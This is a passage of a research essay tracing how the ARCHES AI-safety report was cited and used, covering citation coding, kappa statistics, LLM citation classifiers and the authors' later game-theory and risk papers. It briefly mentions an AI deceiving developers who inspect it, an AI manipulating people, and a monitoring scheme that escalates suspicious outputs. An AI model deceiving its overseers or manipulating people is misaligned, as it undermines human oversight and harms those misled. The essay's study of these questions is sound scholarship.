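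Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.19 / 0.29 ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement can be high even when the coders never mark the same passage. If each coder had marked only two passages as naming a direction, and they had chosen different ones, raw agreement would again be 90 percent, but kappa would be about −0.05.

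Kappa is imprecise when a code is rare. If coder B had swapped one of the five shared passages for one that coder A left unmarked, kappa would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.48. A rough 95 percent interval for the original figure runs from 0.33 to 0.98. The coders should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa for each code. A single kappa for the full codebook could be high just because the word "prepotence" is easy to spot.

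The coders should then discuss the four passages they coded differently and settle on a final code for each. They should calculate kappa from the codes they gave before this discussion, because after it they will agree on every passage.

### What a count of zero allows

Suppose instead that the coders take a random sample of 40 passages and find none that names a direction. At the usual 95 percent level, the true share could still be as high as about 7.5 percent, which is more than most of the shares in the table of schemes. If a share *p* of all passages named a direction, the chance of missing them all would be about (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 7.2 percent. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives 7.5 percent.

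The problem is worse for a single direction. If 10 percent of passages named a direction, and those passages were spread evenly over the 29 directions, each direction would appear in about one passage in 300, and a sample of 40 would usually miss it. The coders would need about 300 passages, none of them naming the direction, even to rule out a share of 1 percent.

These figures assume that the sample is a small share of all citing passages. If ARCHES had only 100, finding none in a random sample of 40 would put the upper limit at five among all 100. It would be better for the coders to read all 100, which would eliminate sampling error, although they could still misread some.

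The sample also has to be random. O'Keefe's paper had 1,812 citations, and Liu, Ding and colleagues took their 200 citing papers from those whose full text they could get. For ARCHES, sampling this way would favour preprints over, say, chapters in expensive books, and the two may use the report differently.

### Can a language model do the coding?

Automatic classifiers used to be nearly useless for the rare categories that matter most here. Li and colleagues trained one on 6,355 citations, and it found 2.9 percent of the "based on" citations.

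Language models made the task easier to set up, since a user can describe the categories in a prompt. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve small and medium-sized open models on two standard collections. It scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. The best model reached an F1 of about 80 out of 100 on the collection with three categories, but only about 62 on the one with six. Further training on examples raised these scores to about 87 and 68. In these tests, offering the categories as a multiple-choice question worked much better than leaving the answer open, and five examples per category tended to work best.

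Gao and colleagues labelled 2,980 citations in statistics papers by hand, then asked several models to label them from the citing sentence and a definition and example of each category. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was wrong 32.7 percent of the time. Because 57.8 percent of the citations were background, always answering "background" would have given an error rate of 42.2 percent, so the model's advantage was modest. When the models only had to separate important citations from incidental ones, Claude's error rate was 26.1 percent, against 31.6 percent for always answering "incidental".

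They also grouped the citations by how many models got them wrong. On the hardest 30 percent, every model's error rate was above 80 percent. This is partly due to how they formed the group, but it suggests that the models tended to fail on the same citations. If so, having several models vote would not help much.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 90 sentences from language-processing papers, which three people had labelled as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Gemini-3-Flash matched the majority label on 73 percent of the sentences (kappa 0.60), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 percent (kappa 0.39). The most common errors involved the mere-mention category. When the two models labelled about 58,000 citations, 92 percent of their disagreements were over whether a citation was a mere mention. Such errors matter most for scoring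 ARCHES, which depends heavily on telling a passing mention from real use.

Some of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong, because the human coders disagreed too. On 77 of the sentences, one person labelled 23 percent as supporting and another labelled 42 percent. More capable models than these two now exist and may do better, but an improvement would be hard to measure against such uncertain labels. None of these tests required the models to identify which part of a document a citation used. That task may well be easier when the passage contains a word like "prepotent", but whoever uses a model for it should check its answers against passages that people have already coded.

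Models are probably most useful here for finding passages that need a second look. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which concerns labelling texts in general, reports that experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed, but only 60 percent where the models often disagreed. Two people could code every passage that cites ARCHES, run several models on the same passages, and reread the ones where the models disagree. They should also reread a few where all the models agree, in case the models share a mistake.

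### What authors leave out

Agreement between coders, human or otherwise, doesn't prove that they have understood a citation. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert made this point in 1977 with a footnote from a paper by Chubin and Moitra, and *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) retells the case. In the footnote, Chubin and Moitra write that Derek Price introduced a distinction between references and citations and that Gilbert and Steve Woolgar then "reiterated" it. This looks like routine credit. But Gilbert and Woolgar had not cited Price where they defined the distinction, so Gilbert suggested that the footnote might be a quiet rebuke. A coder who did not know Gilbert and Woolgar's paper would have no reason to suspect this.

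Simons ran GPT-5 on the footnote 30 times, and it classed the citation of Gilbert and Woolgar as supplementary every time. He then supplied the full papers and asked for 450 alternative readings. The readings mentioned the same clues Gilbert had noticed but seldom treated them as a rebuke. The examples in the prompt also influenced the answers. All eight readings that treated the footnote as a guide for newcomers came from prompts that had mentioned references meant for students. A model can therefore label a passage consistently even when the passage's meaning is open to dispute.

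Language models also write citations now, so the wording of recent papers is weaker evidence of what their authors think. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed citing sentences from papers and had six models fill the gaps. When the original citation was contrasting, the replacement was too in only 35 to 51 percent of cases. In one example, the original sentence cited evidence that language models fail to reason about other people's minds in a practical way, and GPT-5.1 replaced it with a sentence citing evidence that they can. If an author lets a model draft the related-work section, a favorable sentence about ARCHES may reflect the model's tendencies more than the author's opinion.

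The most serious gap in coding is that authors don't have to write down what influenced them. Like a citation count, coding misses a project that grew out of ARCHES but never cites it. It can also give ARCHES too much credit. A student who discovers ARCHES only after finishing an experiment may present the work as an answer to Direction 21 because that makes it sound important. A coder who followed the rules would then have to mark the passage as both "named direction" and "starting point".

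## What citing papers take from ARCHES

Of three citing passages coded by the rules above, none uses prepotence or the delegation taxonomy, and none names one of the 29 directions. Three passages are too few to settle either part of the common view that papers cite ARCHES mostly for prepotence or the taxonomy and rarely for a direction.

### Three citing passages

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) is a research agenda on how AI could help people and machines cooperate. It appeared six months after ARCHES and mentions it in only one sentence, in a footnote, as a recent safety agenda.

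*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is also a research agenda. It lists ARCHES among related agendas and notes that ARCHES deals with multiple stakeholders.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, even if no AI system tried to seize power. It quotes ARCHES's warning about many interacting AI systems. Krueger co-wrote both papers.

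| Work | Year | What the passage uses | Code | Role | ARCHES author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | 2020 | ARCHES as a recent safety agenda | List of agendas | Background | No |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 2021 | ARCHES as a related agenda that covers multiple stakeholders | List of agendas | Background | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | The warning about many interacting systems | Many interacting systems | Background or use | Krueger |

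The footnote in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* shows why it matters to code the citing passage rather than the paper's topic. Several ARCHES directions are about cooperation, including mathematical models of coordination among AI systems (Direction 13), ways to detect whether systems are cooperating or competing (Direction 15), and a better understanding of stable outcomes in which humans are neither destroyed nor replaced (Direction 29). The footnote mentions none of these, but a coder who went by topic could credit ARCHES with all three.

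The passage in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is harder to code. "List of agendas" is the better code, because the passage describes what ARCHES is about without sorting anything into the delegation taxonomy's four cases or dividing delegation into comprehension, instruction and control. But the number of human stakeholders is one of the two things the taxonomy counts, so a coder could argue that Hendrycks and colleagues took something from it. Two careful coders might well disagree, and they should publish the disagreement. If they chose "delegation taxonomy" instead, one passage in three would support the common view.

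*Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to showing framing influence. It quotes the warning and so passes on an idea from ARCHES, which a mention in a list does not do. Whether the quotation counts as "background" or "use" depends on how much the argument relies on it. Kulveit and colleagues make their case separately for the economy, culture and the state, and that case would hold without the quotation, so a strict coder would probably choose "background". Krueger also helped to write ARCHES, so he already knew the warning. If papers that Critch or Krueger worked on are excluded, only two passages remain in the sample, both coded "list of agendas".

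None of the three passages qualifies as a "starting point", so there is no textual evidence in them of direction-level uptake.

### Seven more papers that cite it

At least seven other works have ARCHES in their reference lists. A reference list establishes that a work cites ARCHES, but a coder needs the sentence in the text to know why, so these seven have no code:

- *On Controllability of AI* (2020)
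- *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022)
- *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024)
- *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024)
- *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024)
- *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024)
- *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence

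Codes guessed from titles and neighbouring references may be right, but they rely on resemblance, which the rule for "named direction" is meant to exclude, and they would tend to confirm whatever the coder expected to find. For example, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, so it may cite ARCHES in a sentence listing works on AI risk. The title of *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* suggests an interest in cases with several stakeholders. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* cites a review of cooperation among learning agents, so it may cite ARCHES alongside that review.

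The Google DeepMind plan shows how misleading resemblance to an ARCHES direction can be. One of the plan's building blocks is AI models that can accurately estimate their own uncertainty. The plan describes a lightweight monitoring system that checks a model's outputs and sends only the most suspicious ones to more thorough, resource-intensive oversight. Accurate uncertainty estimates can improve the monitor's decisions about what to send on. This is close to Direction 2, calibrated confidence reports, since a well-calibrated system should be able to judge when to call in a human.

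*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites ARCHES, but not in the passage that explains why uncertainty matters. The reason given there is that thorough oversight will take a lot of resources, so something has to decide where to use it. A hurried coder might still record uptake of Direction 2, because the plan both cites ARCHES and includes work on uncertainty.

The plan's first author, Rohin Shah, is unusual among citing authors because he had discussed the ideas in ARCHES with Critch before publication and summarized the report afterwards. An idea from ARCHES could have reached him before there was a report to cite, and a coder who reads only the plan could not tell whether it had.

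A paper's date gives some evidence of what it took from ARCHES, even without the citing passage. *On Controllability of AI* appeared in August 2020, less than three months after CHAI announced ARCHES. Its author, Roman Yampolskiy, could have added a new section in that time, but ARCHES is unlikely to have prompted the whole project. *On Controllability of AI* also cites a Berkeley course on safety and control for artificial general intelligence, with Critch as the first-named instructor. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* cites the podcast interview with Critch as well as ARCHES. Since both papers cite other sources for Critch's ideas, even a long discussion of prepotence in either one wouldn't show that the idea came from reading ARCHES.

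### How far the sample can test the common view

The ten works are a convenience sample of papers that were easy to find, so they can't be used to estimate rates for all papers that cite ARCHES. Even the rates within the sample are uncertain, because seven of the ten papers are uncoded. If the three coded papers use ARCHES only in the ways already recorded, the share of the ten that uses prepotence could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent, depending on the other seven. The same range applies to the share that names a direction.

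A random sample of three passages wouldn't have been much better. If half of all citing passages used either prepotence or the delegation taxonomy, three random passages would include neither concept one time in eight. If 80 percent did, that would happen only one time in 125. So finding neither concept in three random passages would cast serious doubt on a share of 80 percent, but not on a share of half, which is probably closer to what most people have in mind.

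Refuting the "mostly" part of the view takes a much smaller sample than establishing the "rarely" part. If at least half of all passages contained one or both concepts, the chance that five random passages would contain neither would be about 3 percent at most. To conclude with the usual 95 percent confidence that fewer than one passage in ten names a direction, coders would need 29 random passages in a row that don't name one.

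How the sample was chosen probably matters as much as its size. Two of the three coded passages come from research agendas, and an agenda is a natural place to list other agendas. A doctoral thesis on committee privacy would have less reason to include such a list, and if it cited ARCHES, it might well do so for Direction 21. The sample also leans towards preprints with free full text and contains no passages from 2026. A random draw from the merged list of citing works would avoid both problems.

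For now, the common view remains unproven for papers. The best evidence for it comes from the people who explained ARCHES to others online.

### What forum readers passed on

The ARCHES abstract and the first announcement of the report, from CHAI, both make the research directions easy to see. The announcement opened with the 29 directions and then turned to prepotence. The abstract covers prepotence first but gives the directions more space. The short description on the report's LessWrong page calls it a review of 29 research directions and doesn't explain prepotence. A reader who took only the concepts from ARCHES had probably been told about the directions too.

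Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter nevertheless left out the research directions. A note gives two reasons, length and importance. Length deserves more weight than it might seem to. Roughly half of the later LessWrong post, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, covers the directions, even though most get only a few sentences. A weekly digest that covers many papers couldn't easily have given them that much space. The judgement about importance is also only "on average", so a particular direction might still matter more to a particular reader. The omission is therefore weak evidence about the worth of the directions, but people who read only the newsletter's summary could not have picked a direction from it.

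*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the blog post from October 2020, also leaves the directions aside, calling them extremely interesting but beyond its scope. The later LessWrong summary does nearly the opposite.

| Part of ARCHES | Terminology essay | LessWrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and existential safety | A main theme | Not discussed as a distinction |
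| Delegation taxonomy | A better starting point than "alignment" | A way to organize the directions |
| Prepotence | Defined and compared with superintelligence | Defined as the report's main concern |
| Five types of deployment risk | Absent | All five |
| Research directions | Mentioned but not described | All 29, one by one |
| Side effects of research | Absent | Grouped into common themes |

The terminology essay gives unusually direct evidence that ARCHES's framing influenced its author, who admits to having assumed, without examining the idea, that solving the alignment problem would prevent an AI catastrophe. A comparison with pollution changed the author's mind. Nobody wants a polluted atmosphere, but people still drive to work and fly to see their families, because each person gets the benefit of the trip while everyone shares the pollution. AI systems that each serve their own users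 well could do collective harm in a similar way. The author found this idea surprising and soon came to think it might be right.

Under the coding rules, the essay would get "prepotence", "delegation taxonomy" and "many interacting systems", each with the role "starting point", because its author says that ARCHES and the interview about it prompted the post. This connection is stronger than any in the three academic passages, and it involves no research direction.

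But the essay is better evidence about the podcast than about the report. Its author heard the Future of Life Institute's interview with Critch before writing, and the pollution comparison comes from that interview. The essay has much the same emphasis as the show notes, which stress the need for more accurate terminology, the risks of prepotent AI, and harm from many AI systems and stakeholders in competition. Some of the essay's conclusions also come from the interview. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would make prepotent AI safe, but in the interview Critch concluded that people shouldn't build it, and the essay's author agrees. A later paper that cites ARCHES for this advice may be repeating the podcast.

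The essay repeats Critch's argument that companies will eventually have to solve the single/single case, because nobody will buy a powerful system that doesn't do what its user wants. Cases with many people or many systems offer no such commercial pressure. The essay adds that this difference could affect which research someone decides to do. If a student read this and moved from preference learning to problems with several stakeholders, ARCHES would have influenced the student's career, even if the student never looked at Directions 21 to 29. Under the definitions used here, that is framing influence, though it affects what research gets done more than most framing influence does.

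The LessWrong summary is the best evidence that the directions themselves reached readers, because it does more than copy the headings. It points out that Direction 21, which would keep a committee's discussions private from its AI system, is in tension with Direction 22, which would have the system model how the committee deliberates. It also adds its own division of the agenda, between research that would make an AI system safe and research that would help people make good decisions about AI. Preference learning belongs mostly to the first group and moderating disagreements mostly to the second, while some directions fit both or neither.

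The author also looked for patterns in the side effects. The most common was a false sense of security, which arises when a method works on a weak system but fails on a prepotent one, or works on a single system but fails on a group. Another recurring problem was that research that helps AI systems model human thinking could also help them manipulate people. These observations show that at least one reader learned the method for judging research that Critch and Krueger hoped to illustrate.

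The post passes on directions without pursuing them, so each of its 29 entries would count as a "named direction" but only with the role of "background". If a coder added these 29 mentions to the three academic passages, 29 of the 32 mentions, or about 91 percent, would name a direction. ARCHES would then seem to be known for its research directions, even though all 29 mentions came from a single forum post.

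Readers can also come very close to a direction without naming it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* was struck by what the report calls "AI pollution", the build-up of public algorithms and hardware that someone might combine into a dangerous system. The commenter wondered whether anyone could predict such a combination without already knowing how to build it, and asked when AI organizations should stop publishing their work. The question about prediction is close to Direction 26, which is about finding criteria to identify research groups that might be able to develop prepotent AI. But the comment doesn't mention Direction 26, so its code is "risk scenarios". A keyword search would help little here, because "pollution" refers to a different argument in the terminology essay.

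### Small changes in wording

Summaries can also change a paper's definitions. Critch and Krueger define a technology as prepotent if its *deployment* would transform the Earth in an unstoppable way, but the LessWrong summary says "development" instead. The difference matters when a laboratory builds a powerful system and keeps it switched off. Under the original definition, the system is prepotent if deploying it would have unstoppable effects, whereas under the summary's wording, it is prepotent only if building it would be enough to cause them.

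The summary also overstates the Human Fragility Argument. Critch and Krueger argue that deploying a prepotent system would probably be fatal if nobody had tried to make it safe. The summary says extinction is likely unless people have properly aligned the system. It doesn't distinguish making no effort from making a serious but imperfect one, which may be the most realistic case.

Such changes can help a coder find out what a citing author read. If a paper defines prepotence in terms of development and cites ARCHES, its author may have relied on the summary, much as a copied error in a title suggests that someone took a reference from a textbook. This is only a hint, because two people can make the same mistake independently, but it is a reason to ask the author.

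The codebook also has no code for the terminology essay's main theme, the distinction between safety and existential safety. Coders should add one but apply it cautiously. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) tell the history of what they call AI existential safety, by which they mean preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch deliberately limited the term to extinction itself, because people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on which other futures would be just as bad. The shared term alone doesn't show that Burden and colleagues took it from ARCHES, and if they did, they didn't keep its narrower meaning.

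In the podcast interview, Critch suggested the term "societal-scale risks" for outcomes that are terrible but leave humanity alive. He and Stuart Russell later used it in the title of a 2023 paper, *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*. At least two works from 2026 cite that paper: *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. A citation to *TASRA* doesn't count as a citation to ARCHES, even if the two share some ideas. To find out how much of ARCHES is reflected in such citations, someone would have to trace its authors' later work.

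## Following the authors and their collaborators

Author tracing looks at what the people behind a paper did next, whether or not they cited it. For ARCHES it takes four steps:

1. List everything Critch and Krueger have published, with the date each work first appeared, and draw a line at 30 May 2020, when CHAI announced the report.
2. Add the work of their students and regular co-authors. The acknowledgements in ARCHES help here, because besides the eighteen people Critch talked with at length they name eight who gave editorial feedback.
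3. Match each work to one of the 29 directions, or to none. There may be no citing passage to go by, so the match should rest on the question the work tries to answer. A shared topic is not enough.
4. For each match, find the earliest paper on the same question and record whether it came out before ARCHES.

Without the last step, every later paper by Critch or Krueger looks like a result of ARCHES.

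If a funder wants to know whether anyone did the research that ARCHES describes, work by Critch and Krueger counts as much as anyone else's. But their work is weak evidence that the report persuaded anyone, because they held its views before they wrote it.

Co-authors fall in between. Stuart Russell wrote a paper with Critch in 2017, and both he and Michael Dennis, another Berkeley researcher, are among the eighteen people named in the ARCHES acknowledgements. Either could have picked up an idea long before the report existed. A doctoral student who joins such a project may never read ARCHES, because the supervisor can explain the problem in person.

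### When Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES

Using a single day as the dividing line assumes that the report had no effect before it came out. Critch said he spent two years writing and thinking about it, so he started around the middle of 2018 if he was counting back from publication. The reference list suggests a slightly earlier start. In it, Critch and Krueger say they accessed a blog post by Christiano on 5 December 2017 and the web page of a workshop on fairness on 19 May 2018. They also list Critch's 2017 paper with Russell as due to appear at a 2018 conference, and did not update the entry in the following two years.

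These details suggest treating the period from December 2017 to May 2020 separately. A paper that Critch, Krueger or a close colleague wrote in those years may have shaped the report or grown out of a draft of it, and we can't tell which from its date alone. The details don't prove that anyone was drafting ARCHES in December 2017, since researchers often reuse references from one project in the next.

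### Direction 12 started with a theorem from 2016

Direction 12 concerns open-source equilibria, which are stable outcomes among agents that can read each other's code or otherwise see how the others think. One question in the ARCHES entry is whether a powerful AI system could learn to deceive developers who can inspect it. Critch published a substantial paper in this area two years after ARCHES, so Direction 12 looks at first like a success for the agenda.

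The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so game theorists expect two rational players to end up with 1 point each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that read each other's code before they move. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can do so safely, but adding a comment to one copy will make the two programs defect against each other. Ten years later a group that included Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire had programs look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent would do, so the code no longer had to be identical.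 But these programs needed unlimited computing power.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, removed that requirement. His main example is FairBot, a program that searches for a proof, up to *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch wrote that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome, including himself, got it wrong at first.

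The two programs in fact cooperate if *k* is large enough. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. Critch showed that something similar holds when there is a limit on the length of the proofs. Let □ₖ *p* mean that *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters. In a simplified form, his result is:

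If the system proves that □ₖ *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all large *k*, then it proves *p*(*k*) for all large *k*.

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate. If this statement had a proof of at most *k* characters, both programs would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. This meets the theorem's condition, so the two programs do cooperate for large *k*. The proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, though the argument looks circular.

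Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) took up the same theorem in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They renamed FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and added its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD with a large limit will defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. Around 95 percent of the roughly 100 graduate students and faculty who heard the puzzle about two DUPOCs in Critch and colleagues' talks still guessed wrong.

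The 2022 paper also has new results, including one for programs that act partly at random. If each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 percent for *q* = 0.95. Another result shows that two programs also end up cooperating if each follows the rule "I'll cooperate if that means you will."

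Critch and colleagues then apply these ideas to institutions. They suggest that a company about to let a partner inspect its internal workings should first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows the partner will cooperate. If both companies merely give each other the benefit of the doubt, more openness could lead them both to predict defection and then to defect. The paper lists ten open problems, including whether two DUPOCs could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, and what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD.

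All this only partly fits Direction 12. The ARCHES entry proposes starting with one person and one fairly transparent AI system, a case the 2022 paper doesn't analyse. The paper also doesn't take the next step that Critch and Krueger recommend under Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria, which is to build an equilibrium of this kind around a model of human decision-making. The purpose is to prevent machines that can verify one another from shutting people out of their economy because people are harder to verify.

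Critch would very probably have continued this research even if he had never written ARCHES. He had the central theorem by February 2016, almost two years before the earliest sign of work on the report. Someone tracing the research through only the 2019 journal version would date the theorem to the period when he was already drafting the report. He also had the motive by 2016, since he argued then that automated systems might come to reason about their own design and that of others.

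If ARCHES added anything to the 2022 paper, it was most likely the attention to institutions. The entry for Direction 12 compares open-source games to two nations that spy on each other, and writing it may have led Critch to think about institutions. But Critch, Dennis and Russell also discuss a 2010 paper that had already applied similar mathematics to commitments between human institutions, and ARCHES is not among their 75 references. Most of the 2022 paper is therefore best classed as independent convergence, even though Critch was lead author on ARCHES, because a researcher can include an existing project in an agenda and then continue it.

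Other people have taken an interest in this research, again with no sign that ARCHES led them to it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) discusses the bounded theorem and offers a different way for agents to reason about themselves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites the paper on institutions but not ARCHES, which is by Critch and Krueger and would appear between that paper and the next entry, by Cruciani, in the alphabetical reference list.

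### From multi/multi delegation to societal-scale risks

Critch was also working on problems with several stakeholders before ARCHES. His 2017 paper with Russell, *Servant of Many Masters*, is about a single system that makes decisions for more than one person. ARCHES went further, covering many people and many systems at once (the multi/multi case).

In the September 2020 podcast interview, Critch explained why this case worried him most. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody filled out the authorization forms. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the forms or given a warning. Since several people share the blame, preventing the mistake is nobody's job. Critch therefore expected such harm to stay neglected while companies worked on the single/single case.

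Critch also gave a ranking, which ARCHES avoids. To someone with no preference among research areas, he would recommend delegation with several stakeholders first, then transparency, then robustness. But he thought it mattered far more that people choose something relevant that they find intellectually enriching. The ranking shows what he wanted as of September 2020 for others to work on, but not what he intended when he wrote each entry.

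The Future of Life Institute's notes for the episode call the underlying problem "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell used the same phrase in 2023 for the first of six types of risk in *TASRA*, their taxonomy of societal-scale risks. The taxonomy is based on accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they meant to do it. The first three types closely resemble types in ARCHES:

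| ARCHES (2020) | *TASRA* (2023) |
|---|---|
| No single team is responsible | Diffusion of responsibility |
| The team doesn't recognize that the technology is prepotent | The effect is bigger than expected |
| The team doesn't recognize that it is misaligned | The effect is worse than expected |

The other three types in *TASRA* are willful indifference, use as a weapon by criminals, and use as a weapon by states. ARCHES covers these mostly with one type, deliberate release.

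*TASRA* therefore develops the risk scheme from ARCHES and doesn't pursue any of the 29 directions. Critch's November 2020 post rating research areas fits this path, and he wrote that he had formed its views mostly through writing ARCHES. He scored accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, tied with interpretability for the highest score. Open-source game theory isn't among the ten areas. He rated only areas where groups were already publishing, so he may have left it out because almost nobody else worked on it.

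Burden and colleagues might also have found their broad definition of AI existential safety in Critch's post, which has almost exactly the same one. Critch says there that his definition is a bit more general than the one in ARCHES. If Burden and colleagues took the term from him, they more likely took it from the post. His own focus also widened quickly, from extinction in ARCHES to comparable risks six months later and to societal-scale risks by 2023.

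Krueger's path is different. The ARCHES entry for Direction 29 contains a small-scale parallel to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote in 2025. A business owner named Alice starts a blog, learns that others in her industry outsource theirs, and hires a firm to help with the layout. When she falls too far behind her competitors in the search rankings, she lets the firm choose the headlines too, and eventually has it write everything. Each decision makes sense, but by the end Alice has no role left. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar process in the economy, culture and the state. It doesn't set out to supply the theory Direction 29 asks for, which is an account of games in which nobody gains by replacing the human. It does carry on the concerns of ARCHES about displaced and enfeebled people, which makes it a case of framing influence.

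Krueger also gave his own view in a comment under the newsletter issue that summarized the podcast. The commenter writes "as an author" of ARCHES and disagrees with Critch, so he has to be Krueger. He didn't expect economic incentives to solve the single/single case well enough or soon enough. He then asked Shah to imagine that everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly agreed with his prediction for that case but found it unpersuasive, because Shah's own optimism assumed there would be no jump that sudden. Shah also pointed out that American institutions provide roads and clean water and have avoided nuclear war, and Krueger answered that they were failing on climate change.

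Critch and Krueger had different priorities, which matters when tracing their later work. If Krueger went on to publish on aligning one system with one person, someone relying on Critch's interview might conclude that Krueger had abandoned the agenda, when Krueger had said all along that this problem needed more work.

### A paper that only seems to follow from ARCHES

In December 2020, six months after ARCHES, Critch was the second author of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger et al., 2020). The paper is about a robot that learns what several people want by watching them and then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. But people may have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose the residents of a building share a heating system that learns from how each of them sets the dial. Someone who likes the rooms slightly warm might turn the dial all the way up to outweigh a neighbour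 who likes them cool.

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard makes this hard to prevent. Roughly, if there are more than two possible outcomes and chance plays no part, the only way to give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do is to let one person decide. The December paper avoids this limit by having people first do some work that benefits them and also reveals their preferences. Under its scheme, no single person decides, there can be more than two outcomes, and each person does best by being honest.

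The closest match in ARCHES is Direction 24, on resolving disagreements about plans. Someone who looked only at Critch's publications would find a paper on a multi/single problem published soon after the report and might well record it as new work that ARCHES inspired.

An earlier paper with almost the same title makes that unlikely. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), who did not include Critch or Krueger, had presented the basic idea at a workshop in July, in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They had already adapted Gibbard's theorem to the problem and shown, in a simulated grid world, that a person could sometimes gain by giving the robot a misleading demonstration. They also argued that misleading the robot becomes less attractive when the demonstration itself has a drawback for the person, such as having to sit in an overheated room.

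The July paper appeared less than two months after CHAI's announcement, which left little time to read ARCHES, start a project and get it into a workshop. It builds on a 2016 model of one robot assisting one person, which two of its authors, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, helped develop. Critch joined a project that his Berkeley colleagues had already begun. He and Russell had discussed existential risk at length, so Critch's ideas may have helped start the project, but that influence would have come through conversation.

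### Continued work, new work and no work

The traced papers fall into two groups.

| Later work | Closest direction | Earlier start | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and colleagues (2022) | 12 | Critch's theorem of 2016 | Continued earlier work |
| Fickinger and colleagues (December 2020) | 24 | The workshop paper of July 2020 and the model of 2016 | Continued earlier work |
| *TASRA* (2023) | None | The risk types in ARCHES | New work after ARCHES |
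| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | None, though it is close to 29 | The social conditions in ARCHES | New work after ARCHES |

The two papers that match a direction continue research that was under way before ARCHES came out, while the two that grew out of ARCHES match no direction. Four papers are far too few to show that this holds for everything Critch and Krueger have written. Their complete publication lists, and those of their students, might well include a new project on a numbered direction. For example, a student of Krueger's might have built a test for Direction 15, on telling cooperation from competition, when nobody in the group had published on the question before. Even then, the project would be stronger evidence of Krueger's influence as a supervisor than of the influence of ARCHES.

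A direction that neither author pursued provides a cleaner test. None of these four papers is about Direction 21, privacy for oversight committees. If the full lists confirm that Critch and Krueger left it alone, any later work on it can't be explained as a continuation of their own research, and its origin is worth tracing. If there is no later work, the direction had no visible uptake, though the idea may still have been good.

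### How much do self-citations change the count?

Of the ten citing works in the convenience sample, only *Gradual Disempowerment* has an ARCHES author, so leaving out self-citations reduces the count from ten to nine. Nobody has measured the share of self-citations among all the works that cite ARCHES. Even if the ten had been drawn at random, one self-citation in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

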